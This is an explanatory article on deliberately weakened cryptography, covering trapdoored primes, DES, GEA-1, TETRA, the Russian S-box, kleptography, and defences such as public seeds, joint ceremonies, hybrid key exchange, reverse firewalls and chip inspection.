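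Rigidity doesn't help if the criteria lead to weak curves. Some cryptographers prefer random-looking primes and coefficients because a future attack might exploit the structure that makes a curve fast. No such attack on Curve25519 is publicly known.

### Primes with a hidden structure

Researchers have built a working trapdoor for another kind of constant, the large prime p used in Diffie–Hellman. This older method for agreeing on keys often works modulo p instead of on a curve, and many servers take the same p from a standard. To break a connection, an attacker must solve a discrete logarithm problem, which means finding k given g and the remainder of g^k modulo p. Most of the computation depends only on p, so an attacker who does it once can then break individual connections with fairly little extra work.

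The best known attack, the number field sieve, runs much faster if the attacker knows a polynomial with small coefficients that is suitably related to p. A saboteur can first choose a polynomial f with small coefficients, say of degree 6, then try pairs of large numbers u and v until v^6·f(u/v) is a prime of the right size to use as p.

A small example uses f(x) = x³ + 2x + 5, with u = 13 and v = 8. Then 8³·f(13/8) = 13³ + 2·13·8² + 5·8³ = 2197 + 1664 + 2560 = 6421, which is prime. The number 6421 by itself gives no sign that it was built from f, 13 and 8.

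In *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation*, Fried, Gaudry, Heninger and Thomé (2016) made a 1024-bit prime in this way and then solved a discrete logarithm modulo it in a little over two months on an academic computing cluster. They knew of no earlier computation of this kind for a prime of that size.

An outsider who guesses f can quickly test the guess. But Fried and colleagues used coefficients of a size that allows roughly 2^80 polynomials, and they conclude that detecting the trapdoor from p alone seems out of reach. So the argument about large weak classes gives no reassurance here, because mathematicians have known about this class since the early 1990s and still can't tell whether a given prime belongs to it.

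Publishing the seed solves the problem almost completely. Fewer than one random 1024-bit prime in 2^500 has this kind of structure, so a designer who must derive p from a hash could not realistically find one by trying seeds. Fried and colleagues complain that some standards still omit the seed. For example, RFC 5114, an internet document from 2008, lists a 1024-bit prime without one. Users cannot rule out a trapdoor in that prime, although the missing seed is not evidence of one.

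### Public randomness and joint ceremonies

A designer can give up the choice by publishing the complete recipe first and then taking the seed from an event that nobody controls. *Trap Me If You Can* (Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues, 2015) proposed using national lottery results. The designer then gets only one try, and the chance of a weak curve falls back to ε, provided that nobody rigs the draws and the designer hasn't quietly published many recipes in different places.

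Several parties who distrust each other can also make a seed together. Each picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and they combine the numbers by XOR. If at least one participant's number is random and secret until the reveal, the result is random too, because the others published their hashes before seeing that number and can't change their own afterward. The last participant to reveal can still work out the result first and then refuse to reveal their number, so the rules must cover refusals.

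Some systems need constants that come with a trapdoor. Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, uses short proofs that a payment is valid, which hide who paid and how much. The proofs rely on public points tG, t²G, t³G and so on, where G is a fixed point on a curve. Anyone who knows t can forge proofs and create money. A hash can't supply these points because someone has to compute them from t. In a joint ceremony, many people each hold one factor of t. For the single point tG, it works like this:

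1. The first participant picks a secret random number t₁ and publishes t₁G.
2. The next picks t₂, multiplies the published point by it to get t₁t₂G, and publishes the result with a proof of knowing t₂. Each later participant does the same.
3. Everyone destroys their secret number. The last point published is tG, where t is the product of all the secret numbers.

Suppose all but one of the participants are dishonest and pool their numbers. They know the product c of those numbers, but t is c times the honest participant's number h, which they don't know. On the small curve from the Dual EC example, whose multiples repeat every 19 steps, suppose c = 5. As h runs from 1 to 18, 5h modulo 19 takes each value from 1 to 18 exactly once, so knowing c doesn't help them narrow down t. On a real curve, their only other evidence is the points published just before and just after the honest participant's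 turn, and getting h from those means solving the discrete logarithm problem. They can't steal h either if the honest participant has destroyed it.

Without the proofs, the last participant could discard everyone else's work and publish sG for a number s they chose. Anyone can check the proofs afterwards and confirm that each point was built on the one before.

Outsiders can't check that a participant destroyed their number, so they have to trust that at least one participant was honest, worked independently of the rest, and used a computer that picked a random number and didn't leak it. Zcash's first ceremony had only six participants. One was Edward Snowden, who took part under a pseudonym and disclosed it in 2022. Ethereum, another digital currency, opened its 2023 ceremony to the public and received more than 140,000 contributions. People who didn't trust the other participants could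 contribute themselves, and then needed to trust only their own computer and software.

A ceremony also can't correct a mistake in the underlying mathematics. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that the published method for making Zcash's constants produced extra values that should have stayed secret. The public record of the ceremony contained them, and anyone who noticed could have used them to counterfeit coins without knowing t. The company fixed the flaw that October, disclosed it the next year, and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

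## Open review of a cipher's design

A designer can explain how every constant was chosen and still have weakened the algorithm that uses them. The usual safeguard is to publish the algorithm and let other cryptographers try to break it.

### How reviewers work

A block cipher scrambles each block of data by repeating a fairly weak step, called a round. A typical round mixes in part of the key, replaces small groups of bits using a substitution table, and spreads the changes across the block. AES, the cipher most of the world uses, has 10 rounds when the key is 128 bits long. Reviewers attack versions with fewer rounds first. Published attacks that are much faster than trying every key reach at most 7 of the 10 rounds, so users would probably get some warning before an attack reached all 10.

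Many of these attacks use differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for an output difference that turns up too often. The difference between two numbers is their XOR, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ. Take a table that replaces the numbers 0 to 7 with 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 4, 5 and 2. The input pairs with a difference of 1 are (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), and their outputs differ by 1, 5, 3 and 7. An attacker who knows only that the inputs differ by 1 therefore has a one-in-four chance of guessing the output difference. If the same odds applied in every round, the guesses would be right through 10 rounds for about one pair in a million. A table that XORed each input with 5 would give no protection, because the output difference would always equal the input difference.

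Reviewers also look for structure that the designers haven't explained. If they find some, they compare the component with randomly drawn ones to see how often the same structure appears by chance.

If every attempt to break a cipher fails, the reviewers can report only that, after a certain amount of work, nobody has published an attack that needs less than a certain amount of computing resources. For AES, that work includes more than 25 years of attempts by much of the field. The same report is much weaker evidence for a cipher that few people have studied.

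### DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The NSA had worked on it with IBM, and the design criteria for its eight substitution tables were secret, so many cryptographers suspected a backdoor in the tables.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, and the DES tables resisted it much better than random tables would. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that this was because the designers had built in safeguards against the method, and that an attacker would need more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text to use it. He also published eight criteria for the tables, though De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that it is still unknown how IBM generated the tables.

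The weakness in DES was its key length, which was public. According to an NSA history quoted in Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency helped strengthen the tables but tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which left an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 would have. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

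So the unexplained structure in DES was there to protect users. But IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before the public did, so the absence of a published attack can be weak evidence that nobody knows of one.

### GEA-1

In 1998 experts at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed GEA-1 to encrypt mobile data on 2G phone networks. ETSI kept the algorithm secret, but an anonymous source eventually gave it to researchers, who published their analysis in 2021.

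GEA-1 turns a 64-bit key and some public values into a 64-bit seed, then uses the seed to fill three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register produces a stream of bits, and the XOR of the three streams encrypts the data. A and C together hold 64 bits, so they should have 2^64 possible starting states. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2022) shows that they have only 2^40.

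A toy version has a seed of four bits, s₁ to s₄. Register A holds s₁ ⊕ s₂ and s₃ ⊕ s₄, where ⊕ means XOR, and register C holds s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ ⊕ s₄ and s₁. Each register can take all four of its possible values, so neither looks wrong on its own. But the first bit of C is always the XOR of the two bits of A, so the two registers together have 8 starting states instead of 16. GEA-1 loses 24 bits in this way.

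To exploit this, an attacker needs 64 bits of the combined stream, which can come from a predictable stretch of a message. The attacker computes B's stream for all 2^32 of its starting states and stores the results. For each of the 2^40 states of A and C, the attacker then XORs their streams with the known bits and looks for the result among the stored streams. A match reveals the state of all three registers, from which the attacker can recover the key. This takes about 2^40 steps, or two and a half hours on a laptop, instead of 2^64 steps.

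To estimate the odds of an accident, the researchers drew about a million random sets of registers of the same sizes and measured the loss for each. The worst pair of the same two sizes lost 9 bits. Beierle, Beyne and colleagues extrapolate from these results in *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers* that a designer would need roughly 2^47 random tries to get a loss of 24 bits. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds to getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row. The chance of doing that once is one in 13,983,816, so the chance of doing it twice in a row is about one in 2^47.5, close to the researchers' estimate.

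The extrapolation goes well beyond what the experiment observed, so the exact odds are uncertain, but there is other evidence of intent. The loss leaves almost exactly 40 bits of strength, and France allowed the export of 40-bit encryption after 1998. According to the design document, the algorithm "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". The case still had a gap, because 2^47 tries would have taken too much computation in the 1990s. The later paper filled it by showing how to start from the wanted overlap and search for registers that produce it, which takes far less computation.

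GEA-1 therefore had a backdoor but not a trapdoor, since anyone who studied the algorithm could exploit the weakness. Phones still supported GEA-1 after the export rules ended. They were supposed to drop it in 2013, but the researchers found it in Android phones and iPhones in 2021. An attacker could record data protected by the stronger GEA-3, then force the phone to use GEA-1 with the same key and recover that key. The researchers found no sign that GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, was deliberately weakened, although they could break it in about four months on a server.

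### TETRA

TETRA is a European radio standard that police, armed forces and industrial companies use around the world. It originally had four secret ciphers, all with 80-bit keys. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from a radio and published the first in-depth public analysis in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). They found that one of the ciphers, TEA1, reduces its key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion keys to try instead of 2^80, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute.

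The algorithm cuts the key in an explicit step, so no estimate of odds is needed to show that the weakening was deliberate. Crypto Museum reports that, according to one of the developers, the reduction was necessary for export approval, was part of ETSI's specification and was clearly visible in the code. Customers, however, could see neither the specification nor the code and thought they had bought 80-bit encryption. Some governments evidently knew it was weaker. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian radios for Iran, that described the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

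Export rules determined who received the weak cipher. According to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, a news report, police forces outside Europe could get TEA3 if the EU considered their country friendly, and otherwise only TEA1. But pipelines, railways and electricity grids in the United States also used TEA1. TETRA doesn't authenticate individual transmissions, so an intruder whose radio is on the network can also send false ones.

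In 2025 the Dutch researchers reported a similar problem in an extra layer of end-to-end encryption that some users add to TETRA. The product they examined reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits. ETSI has now published the TETRA ciphers, and other cryptographers have begun to examine them. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* starts with TEA3.

### The Russian substitution table

Two Russian standards, the hash function Streebog and the block cipher Kuznyechik, use the same substitution table, called π, which replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. Its designers published the table but not how they made it. In 2019 Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French research institute Inria, showed in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* that π has a simple structure, which he concluded must be deliberate.

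The structure comes from treating the 256 bytes as a finite field, a set whose elements can be added, multiplied and divided without leaving the set. This field contains a smaller field of 16 elements. Multiplying the 15 non-zero elements of the smaller field by a fixed non-zero byte gives a group of 15, and 17 such groups cover all the bytes except 0. Adding a fixed byte to all 16 elements gives a block of 16, and 16 such blocks cover all the bytes. The table maps 16 of the groups into 16 different blocks, arranging the elements of each group in the same pattern. It maps the last group and the byte 0 to the 16 remaining bytes.

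Such tables are too rare to find by random sampling, but they can be counted. There are 15! (about 2^40) possible patterns within a group. Five bytes determine how the groups go to the blocks, which gives at most another 2^40 possibilities, and there are 16 ways to set up the field. At most about 2^84 of the 256! (about 2^1684) possible tables therefore have this structure, so the probability that a random table has it is at most about one in 2^1600.

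Even under generous assumptions, the odds that the structure Perrin found arose by chance are only about one in 2^1400. This estimate allows for the objections that any table looks special if one searches long enough, and that the designers may have gone through many tables before choosing this one. It is based on the assumptions that reviewers would have been just as struck by 2^100 other structures of this size and that the designers tried 2^100 tables.

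The designers defended the table in a memo to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 2, the international working group on cryptographic standards. They wrote that they had made it in 2007 by "pseudorandom search" for resistance to differential and other attacks, and that years of analysis had found no weakness. Peyrin (2021) adds in *Inserting Backdoors in Tweakable Block Ciphers* that they later claimed to have lost the program. A search among random tables can't explain the structure, so their account is either false or leaves out the most important step.

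This doesn't mean they planted a backdoor. Structured tables can be cheaper to build into chips, and the table in AES has a well-known algebraic structure that its designers explained from the start. A designer of the Belarusian standard BelT also explained his team's choice of a structured table when asked, and Perrin sees nothing wrong with it. The Russian table worries him because Streebog's next step, which spreads changes across the block, uses the same finite field. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, a message to an internet standards mailing list, he points out that both parts therefore interact with the same groups and blocks. Researchers have built backdoored ciphers that work by keeping data inside such groups from one round to the next.

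But nobody has shown that Streebog or Kuznyechik does this. In *The MALICIOUS Framework* (2020), Peyrin and Wang knew of no attack based on the structure, and none seems to have appeared since. In GEA-1, the improbable structure was itself the weakness, and the design document gave a motive. There is strong evidence that the Russian table was deliberately designed and misleadingly explained, but no evidence that it contains a backdoor.

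### Backdoors that researchers planted

Cryptographers have built backdoored designs to learn what reviewers might miss. In 1997 Vincent Rijmen, later a co-designer of AES, and Bart Preneel hid a regularity in large substitution tables and claimed that nobody could find it. Others found a way to recover it the following year. In 2014 Jean-Philippe Aumasson and colleagues changed the constants of the hash function SHA-1 so that they could produce two files with the same fingerprint, while this remained impractical for everyone else. If one file were harmless and the other harmful, an attacker could get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other.

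Peyrin and Wang's design of 2020 is more ambitious. It is a block cipher with an additional public input, called a tweak, which lets a user vary the cipher without changing the key. The backdoor works in three steps:

1. The designer picks two secret tweaks and hashes each of them to get the values that the cipher will mix in at every round.
2. The designer then chooses the step that spreads changes across the block so that, under these two tweaks, a particular difference between two messages never reaches a substitution table. The difference passes through almost the whole cipher with certainty.
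3. To attack a user, the designer gets suitable messages encrypted under both tweaks. The way the difference changes in the final rounds reveals the key.

An outsider who knows exactly how the backdoor works must still find two tweaks whose hashes differ in the right way to use it. That is about as hard as finding two inputs with the same hash, which takes around 2^128 steps for a 256-bit output. However, Tim Beyne and Chaoyun Li soon showed that outsiders could find other pairs of tweaks that also broke most versions of the cipher. Using the backdoor also reveals it, because anyone who sees the two tweaks can use them.

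Beierle, Beyne and colleagues describe a trivial way to hide such a secret. A designer could add a step that hashes an input and returns the key if the result equals a fixed number. No outsider could find the right input, but any reviewer would ask what the step was for. The researchers therefore also built more natural-looking ciphers, including one that uses the AES round.

Peyrin credits a 1995 paper by Matt Blaze and colleagues with the argument that a perfectly hidden trapdoor is unlikely in an ordinary cipher. Suppose Bob publishes a cipher with such a trapdoor. Alice picks a random key, uses it to encrypt her message and a few agreed texts with Bob's cipher, and sends him the results. Bob uses the trapdoor to recover her key from the encrypted agreed texts, and only he can then read the message. The cipher serves as a public key and the trapdoor as the private key. Beierle, Beyne and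 colleagues (2022) write in their slides that a backdoor with all the desirable properties "gives public key encryption".

Every widely used public-key system relies on mathematical structure such as large primes or elliptic curves, and is far slower than an ordinary cipher. A perfect trapdoor in a cipher as fast as AES would make it a much faster public-key system, so an agency that could hide one would have made a major discovery. Peyrin and Wang's cipher can't be used this way because Alice would have to encrypt under the secret tweaks, and Bob can't tell her what they are without telling everyone.

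The argument applies only to trapdoors. A designer who knows an attack that the public has not discovered needs no secret value, and the history of DES shows that designers can know such attacks.

### Simon, Speck and open competitions

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for very small devices, and then asked ISO to standardize them. The designs are simple; Speck, for example, uses only addition, XOR and bit rotation, which leaves little room for hidden structure. But the NSA at first gave no analysis or justification of the designs, and experts from several countries distrusted the agency after Dual EC. The NSA withdrew the versions with the smallest blocks. Peyrin dates ISO's rejection to 2017, though the formal vote to cancel the project was in April 2018. Later that year another ISO committee included both ciphers in standards for radio tags.

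No published attack breaks the full versions of either cipher, so the objection was to the designer and the missing explanation. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting a standard when alternatives exist, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor. The same is true of Kuznyechik, although its designers gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence, which is worse than giving none.

An open competition reduces the need to trust a single designer. NIST called for a replacement for DES in 1997 and received 15 acceptable candidates from several countries. Each team had reason to attack the others' designs and to explain its own. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which became AES. NIST later held similar competitions for a hash function and for algorithms that resist quantum computers.

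The organizer can still influence the design after the contest. In 2013 NIST proposed lowering some of Keccak's security levels to make the winning hash function faster, and dropped the proposal only after cryptographers objected. A competition can also overlook a weakness for years. In July 2022 NIST kept a scheme called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, 11 years after cryptographers had published the idea behind the scheme.

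### Combining two algorithms

Users who don't fully trust either of two algorithms can use both. With ordinary ciphers, they can generate a stream of bits from each, using independent keys, and XOR both streams with the message. If someone breaks one of the ciphers, the message is still encrypted with the other. A user who suspects both the NSA and the designers of Kuznyechik could combine a cipher from each, and would be safe unless somebody could break both. The keys must be independent, because otherwise a backdoor that reveals one cipher's key reveals the other's too.

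The same idea is now at the center of a dispute over post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer could break today's public-key systems, and an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. In 2024 NIST therefore published ML-KEM, a new key-agreement method that came out of its competition. Major browsers combine it with an older method based on Curve25519. Each method gives the two sides a shared secret, and they hash both secrets together to get the key. An attacker who knows only one secret can't predict the key.

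Computing the final key as just k₁ ⊕ k₂ can expose it to an attacker who has broken the second method. The attacker replaces the second half of a recorded exchange with one whose secret is a known value, k₃, and sends the exchange to the recipient again. If the attacker can learn the key the recipient now computes, k₁ ⊕ k₃, XORing it with k₃ gives k₁. The attacker already has k₂ from breaking the second method, and can therefore compute the original key. Hashing the secrets together with the public messages of the exchange prevents this, because changing a message then gives an unrelated key. Combining signatures is simpler, since the recipient only has to check that both are valid before accepting a document.

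The NSA doesn't require such combinations for US national security systems and says it has confidence in the new algorithms alone. The German and French security agencies recommend combining them with older ones. In 2025 a working group of the IETF, which writes internet standards, took up a proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM by itself, and Bernstein objected and appealed. Supporters of the proposal argue that a combination requires more code, leaves more room for mistakes and will force a second migration once quantum computers make the older half useless. Opponents reply that ML-KEM is young and that keeping the older algorithm as a safeguard adds little overhead. The Curve25519 half adds 32 bytes in each direction, while ML-KEM at its usual size adds more than a thousand.

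The opponents have the better case for now. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, but always together with Curve25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, Curve25519 still protected the recorded connections. Combining two algorithms protects in the same way against a trapdoor in either one, without anyone having to establish whether a trapdoor exists.

It doesn't protect against a fault that the two halves share, such as a backdoor in the random number generator that supplies both.

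## Testing and certifying finished products

Cryptographers can study a published cipher for decades, but users buy a chip or program that its maker says contains the cipher. Many governments buy such products only after an independent laboratory has tested them. In the United States and Canada, the usual standard is FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic modules, the chips, cards and software libraries that hold keys and encrypt data. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the current version takes its requirements and test methods from international standards, and certificates under the previous version were due to move to a historical list in September 2026. Common Criteria (ISO 15408) is a broader scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against a written list of security claims. According to *Cryptographic Testing*, by the test laboratory atsec, correct algorithms are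 a prerequisite for FIPS 140-3 module testing and for American Common Criteria evaluations.

### What a certification test checks

The basic check is a known-answer test. The tester gives the product a fixed key and message and compares the output with the correct one. Some algorithms, including many signature schemes, give a different valid output each time. For these, Mozilla's *VE 09*, a checklist from an older version of FIPS 140, also allows a pair-wise consistency test, in which the module signs data with a private key and checks the signature with the matching public key.

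Laboratories run many such tests. For AES, they include a chain of 100,000 encryptions in which each output helps set the next input. The module also tests itself when it starts and must stop working if an answer is wrong, but these self-tests cover much less. According to a comment in *fips140 selftests*, a Linux kernel source file, FIPS 140-2 required only one test input per algorithm.

Known-answer tests are good at catching accidental errors. AES looks up a byte in its 256-entry substitution table 160 times per encryption with a 128-bit key. A chip with one wrong entry would therefore get about 1 − (255/256)^160, or 47%, of encryptions wrong. A set of twenty random tests would miss the error about four times in a million.

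A saboteur can easily evade these tests, for example by making the chip output its key only when the message equals a secret 128-bit number. By the 3/n rule, passing the tests limits only how often the chip fails on random inputs. The self-test adds little, since whoever controls the product can also change the test, as the intruder at Juniper did.

Random number generators need different checks because their output has no correct answer to check against. FIPS 140-3 requires compliance, where applicable, with SP 800-90B, NIST's standard for the physical noise sources that feed these generators. Its health tests are designed to detect signs that the source has failed. One raises an alarm when the same value repeats too many times in a row. If the maker claims H bits of unpredictability per sample and accepts a false alarm rate of 2^−20, the limit is 1 + 20/H, rounded up. For perfectly random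 bits, H is 1, so 21 identical bits in a row set off the alarm. Another test counts how often one value appears in a longer window.

Both tests will detect a broken wire, but neither would detect a saboteur replacing the noise with encryptions of 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key only he knows.

Laboratories also examine documents and sometimes source code, so certification can catch more than these tests do. But it is meant to establish that a product conforms to listed requirements. If the requirements contain a trapdoor, a conforming product contains it too, as the certified products with Dual EC did.

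### Random-looking output that carries a secret

In *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, Young and Yung (1996) described how a sealed device could leak its owner's secrets through outputs that look normal. They called this kleptography. In the subtitle, they asked whether users should trust Capstone, an NSA-designed encryption chip whose cipher was then secret.

Encryption devices constantly produce numbers that are supposed to be random, such as keys and the starting values sent with encrypted messages. A backdoored device can encrypt some of its owner's secrets under the attacker's public key and use the result in place of a random number. The result looks random to everyone except the attacker, who intercepts it and decrypts it with the private key.

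No statistical test can detect this unless it also breaks the encryption. Suppose a test flags 5% of truly random strings and 15% of the strings from the dishonest device. Anyone could then use the test to tell encryptions under the attacker's public key from random strings. But the attacker can choose an encryption method whose output no known practical method can distinguish from random bits, so such a test would be a cryptographic discovery. Collecting more data doesn't get around this problem.

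Opening the device exposes the backdoor, because the attacker's public key is inside, but doesn't let the examiner use the backdoor. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* describes a simpler backdoor in which the device generates its keys from a fixed seed, so anyone who extracts the seed can also compute the keys.

In 2014 Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway extended the idea to attacks that replace an encryption program with a dishonest version. They proved that an attacker can do this undetectably to any ordinary cipher scheme that uses enough randomness, and can recover the user's whole key. "Undetectably" here means that, under a standard assumption, no efficient test with black-box access can distinguish the dishonest program from the honest one.

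Their attack leaks the user's key through the choice of encryption, without putting false random numbers in the message. The scheme is randomized, so each message has many valid encryptions. The dishonest program makes one and feeds it to a function that depends on the attacker's secret and returns a single bit. If that bit matches the key bit being leaked, the program sends the encryption. Otherwise it encrypts the message again with new randomness. This takes two attempts per message on average, and 128 messages are enough to leak a 128-bit key.

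The recipient can decrypt every message normally. The program favours half of the possible encryptions, but that half looks like a random selection to anyone without the attacker's secret. A tester who timed the program might notice the extra attempts, since the proof covers only what the program outputs, not how long it takes. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz note in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* that Bellare and his co-authors found widely used protocols vulnerable to such substitutions, including TLS and SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers.

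### Leaving the device no choice

Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proposed encryption without random choices. The device numbers its messages and uses each number in place of a random value. Each combination of key, message and number then has exactly one valid encryption. A user can repeat the calculation on another computer, and if the results differ, one of the two machines is faulty or has been subverted.

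A drawback of this method is that the device must remember the last number it used, even after a power failure or a restored backup, because reusing a number can expose messages. The method also doesn't work for public-key encryption, which needs randomness. Without randomness, an eavesdropper who suspects that a message says "yes" could encrypt "yes" with the public key and see whether the result matches.

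Yung, Russell and colleagues (2015), in *Cliptography*, point out that the proof assumes honest key generation. Correct encryption doesn't help if the attacker can predict the key the device picked. The proof also assumes that the dishonest program never produces a message the recipient can't decrypt. An attacker who accepts a tiny risk of such a failure can use a secret trigger like the one above, which works against every encryption scheme, with or without random choices. Testing the device in advance won't find the trigger, but once the attacker uses it, recomputing the messages the device sent will reveal the leak. The user needs a second, honest computer with access to the keys and messages to do this. To prevent the leak, that computer must check each message before the device sends it.

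### Drawing randomness from separate sources

Keys have to be random, but the randomness doesn't have to come from one supplier. A user can XOR the outputs of two independent generators, and the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is sound, just as a joint ceremony needs only one honest contributor.

The two generators' outputs need to be independent, because a dishonest generator that has access to the honest one's output r before giving its own can output r ⊕ c. The XOR of the two is then c, a number the attacker chose. Hashing the two outputs together makes this much harder, but the dishonest generator can still try different outputs until a few bits of the hash match what the attacker wants. Controlling 20 bits takes about a million tries.

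This defence requires a second generator and an honest component to combine the outputs. That component is easier to check than a generator because its inputs completely determine its output. A user with only one generator can hash its output with their own key. But according to Yung and colleagues, the proof that this removes a backdoor assumes that whoever chose the generator's constants didn't know the key when choosing them.

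### Reverse firewalls

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz put a separate machine, called a reverse firewall, between the user's computer and the network. It adds its own randomness to the messages, so a dishonest computer's choices no longer carry information.

Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve shows how this can work. Normally Alice picks a secret number a and sends aG, where G is a fixed point, and Bob picks b and sends bG. Both can then compute abG, which serves as their shared key. A firewall picks a random number r and multiplies the points passing through in both directions by it:

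1. Alice sends aG, and the firewall forwards raG to Bob.
2. Bob sends bG, and the firewall forwards rbG to Alice.
3. Alice computes a(rbG) and Bob computes b(raG), which are the same point.

On the small curve from the Dual EC example, whose multiples repeat every 19 steps, take a = 4, b = 7 and r = 3. Bob receives 12G and computes 84G. Alice receives 21G, which is 2G, and computes 8G. Since 84 = 4·19 + 8, both get the same point. If Alice's computer chose a = 4 to signal an eavesdropper, the firewall destroys the signal, because the eavesdropper sees only raG, which is equally likely to be any multiple from G to 18G. The firewall must reject a = 0, which it can't disguise.

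The firewall has r but neither a nor b, so it can't compute the shared key from the messages that pass through it. Users therefore don't have to trust it with secrets, and they can put several firewalls from different suppliers in a row. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require that security hold if any one of the firewalls, or the user's own computer, works correctly.

The main drawback of reverse firewalls is that many protocols don't tolerate changes to their messages. If Alice signs aG and the firewall changes it to raG, Bob will reject it because the signature no longer matches. *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World* therefore presents a signed protocol built to work with a firewall, and *Guarding the Signal* (2025) addresses secure messaging. Earlier constructions also didn't automatically guarantee security when several protocols run at once, a problem that Chakraborty, Magri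 and colleagues set out to solve. All traffic has to pass through an honest firewall, and changing the contents of messages doesn't stop a device from leaking information through their timing.

### Tampering with transistors

Even if a program has no backdoor, a saboteur can put one in the circuitry of the chip that runs it. This is called a hardware Trojan. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, presented in 2013 and extended the next year (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), describes a particularly subtle kind. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output permanently at 0 or 1 without adding or moving any wires.

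The researchers applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage holds a random 128-bit key k and a random 128-bit number c, and encrypts c with AES to produce the output. Becker (2013) explains in his slides that the altered version fixes all of k and all but n bits of c. With n = 32, only about 4.3 billion outputs are possible, and someone who knows the fixed bits can try them all. The output still passed NIST's suite of statistical tests, because AES turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

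A tester who suspected this fault could still find it. If there are only 2^32 possible values, about ten pairs should match among 300,000 independently generated outputs, whereas truly random 128-bit outputs would almost never repeat. An attacker could raise n to make repeats rarer, but would then have more values to search.

The chip's built-in self-test was the other obstacle. It feeds the last stage a fixed input, reduces the 512 bits of output to a short checksum, and compares that with a stored value. The altered circuit gives the wrong output, but the attacker can choose the bits that the alteration fixes so that the checksum still matches. If the checksum has 32 bits, about one choice in 4.3 billion works, and a computer can find one by trial. For security reasons, the design allowed no other functional test. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing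 Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) describe the altered generator as compliant with FIPS 140-2 and SP 800-90.

The attack works only if the saboteur knows the test input in advance. If the buyer chose a new input after the factory had made the chip, and knew the right checksum for it, the altered circuit would almost certainly fail the test. The work shows what a saboteur could do with a chip design, but it isn't evidence that Intel's processors contain such a change. In 2014 Becker and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan in practice.

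### Comparing a chip with its design

Most companies that design chips send the design file to an outside factory, which could alter it. Examiners can check for alterations by removing the chip's layers, photographing what remains with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the file.

Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files instead, and the others looked for mismatches without knowing where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports these results:

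| | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes made | 40 |
| Changes found | 37 |
| Changes missed | 3, all on the 28 nm chip |
| False alarms | 500 among more than 1.5 million cells |

A cell is a small standard circuit, such as one that inverts a bit. The false alarm rate, about one cell in 3,000, is low enough for people to examine each alarm. Most of the false alarms also came from the 28 nm chip. Puschner's team hoped that better images and algorithms would solve the problem.

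In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images. They averaged many pictures of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots. This method missed none of the changes and gave fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one.

But a saboteur could have made changes that were harder to detect than those 40. In all four generations, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that look the same in the images but do different things. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The researchers used such swaps to build a backdoor into Ibex, a small processor core. The backdoor gives an ordinary program privileges it shouldn't have, and inspection with images like these would not reveal it.

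Microscopy that shows dopants might distinguish some of the ambiguous cells and could in principle expose changes like Becker's, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid these cells, and say that doing so would have little effect on a chip's size or speed.

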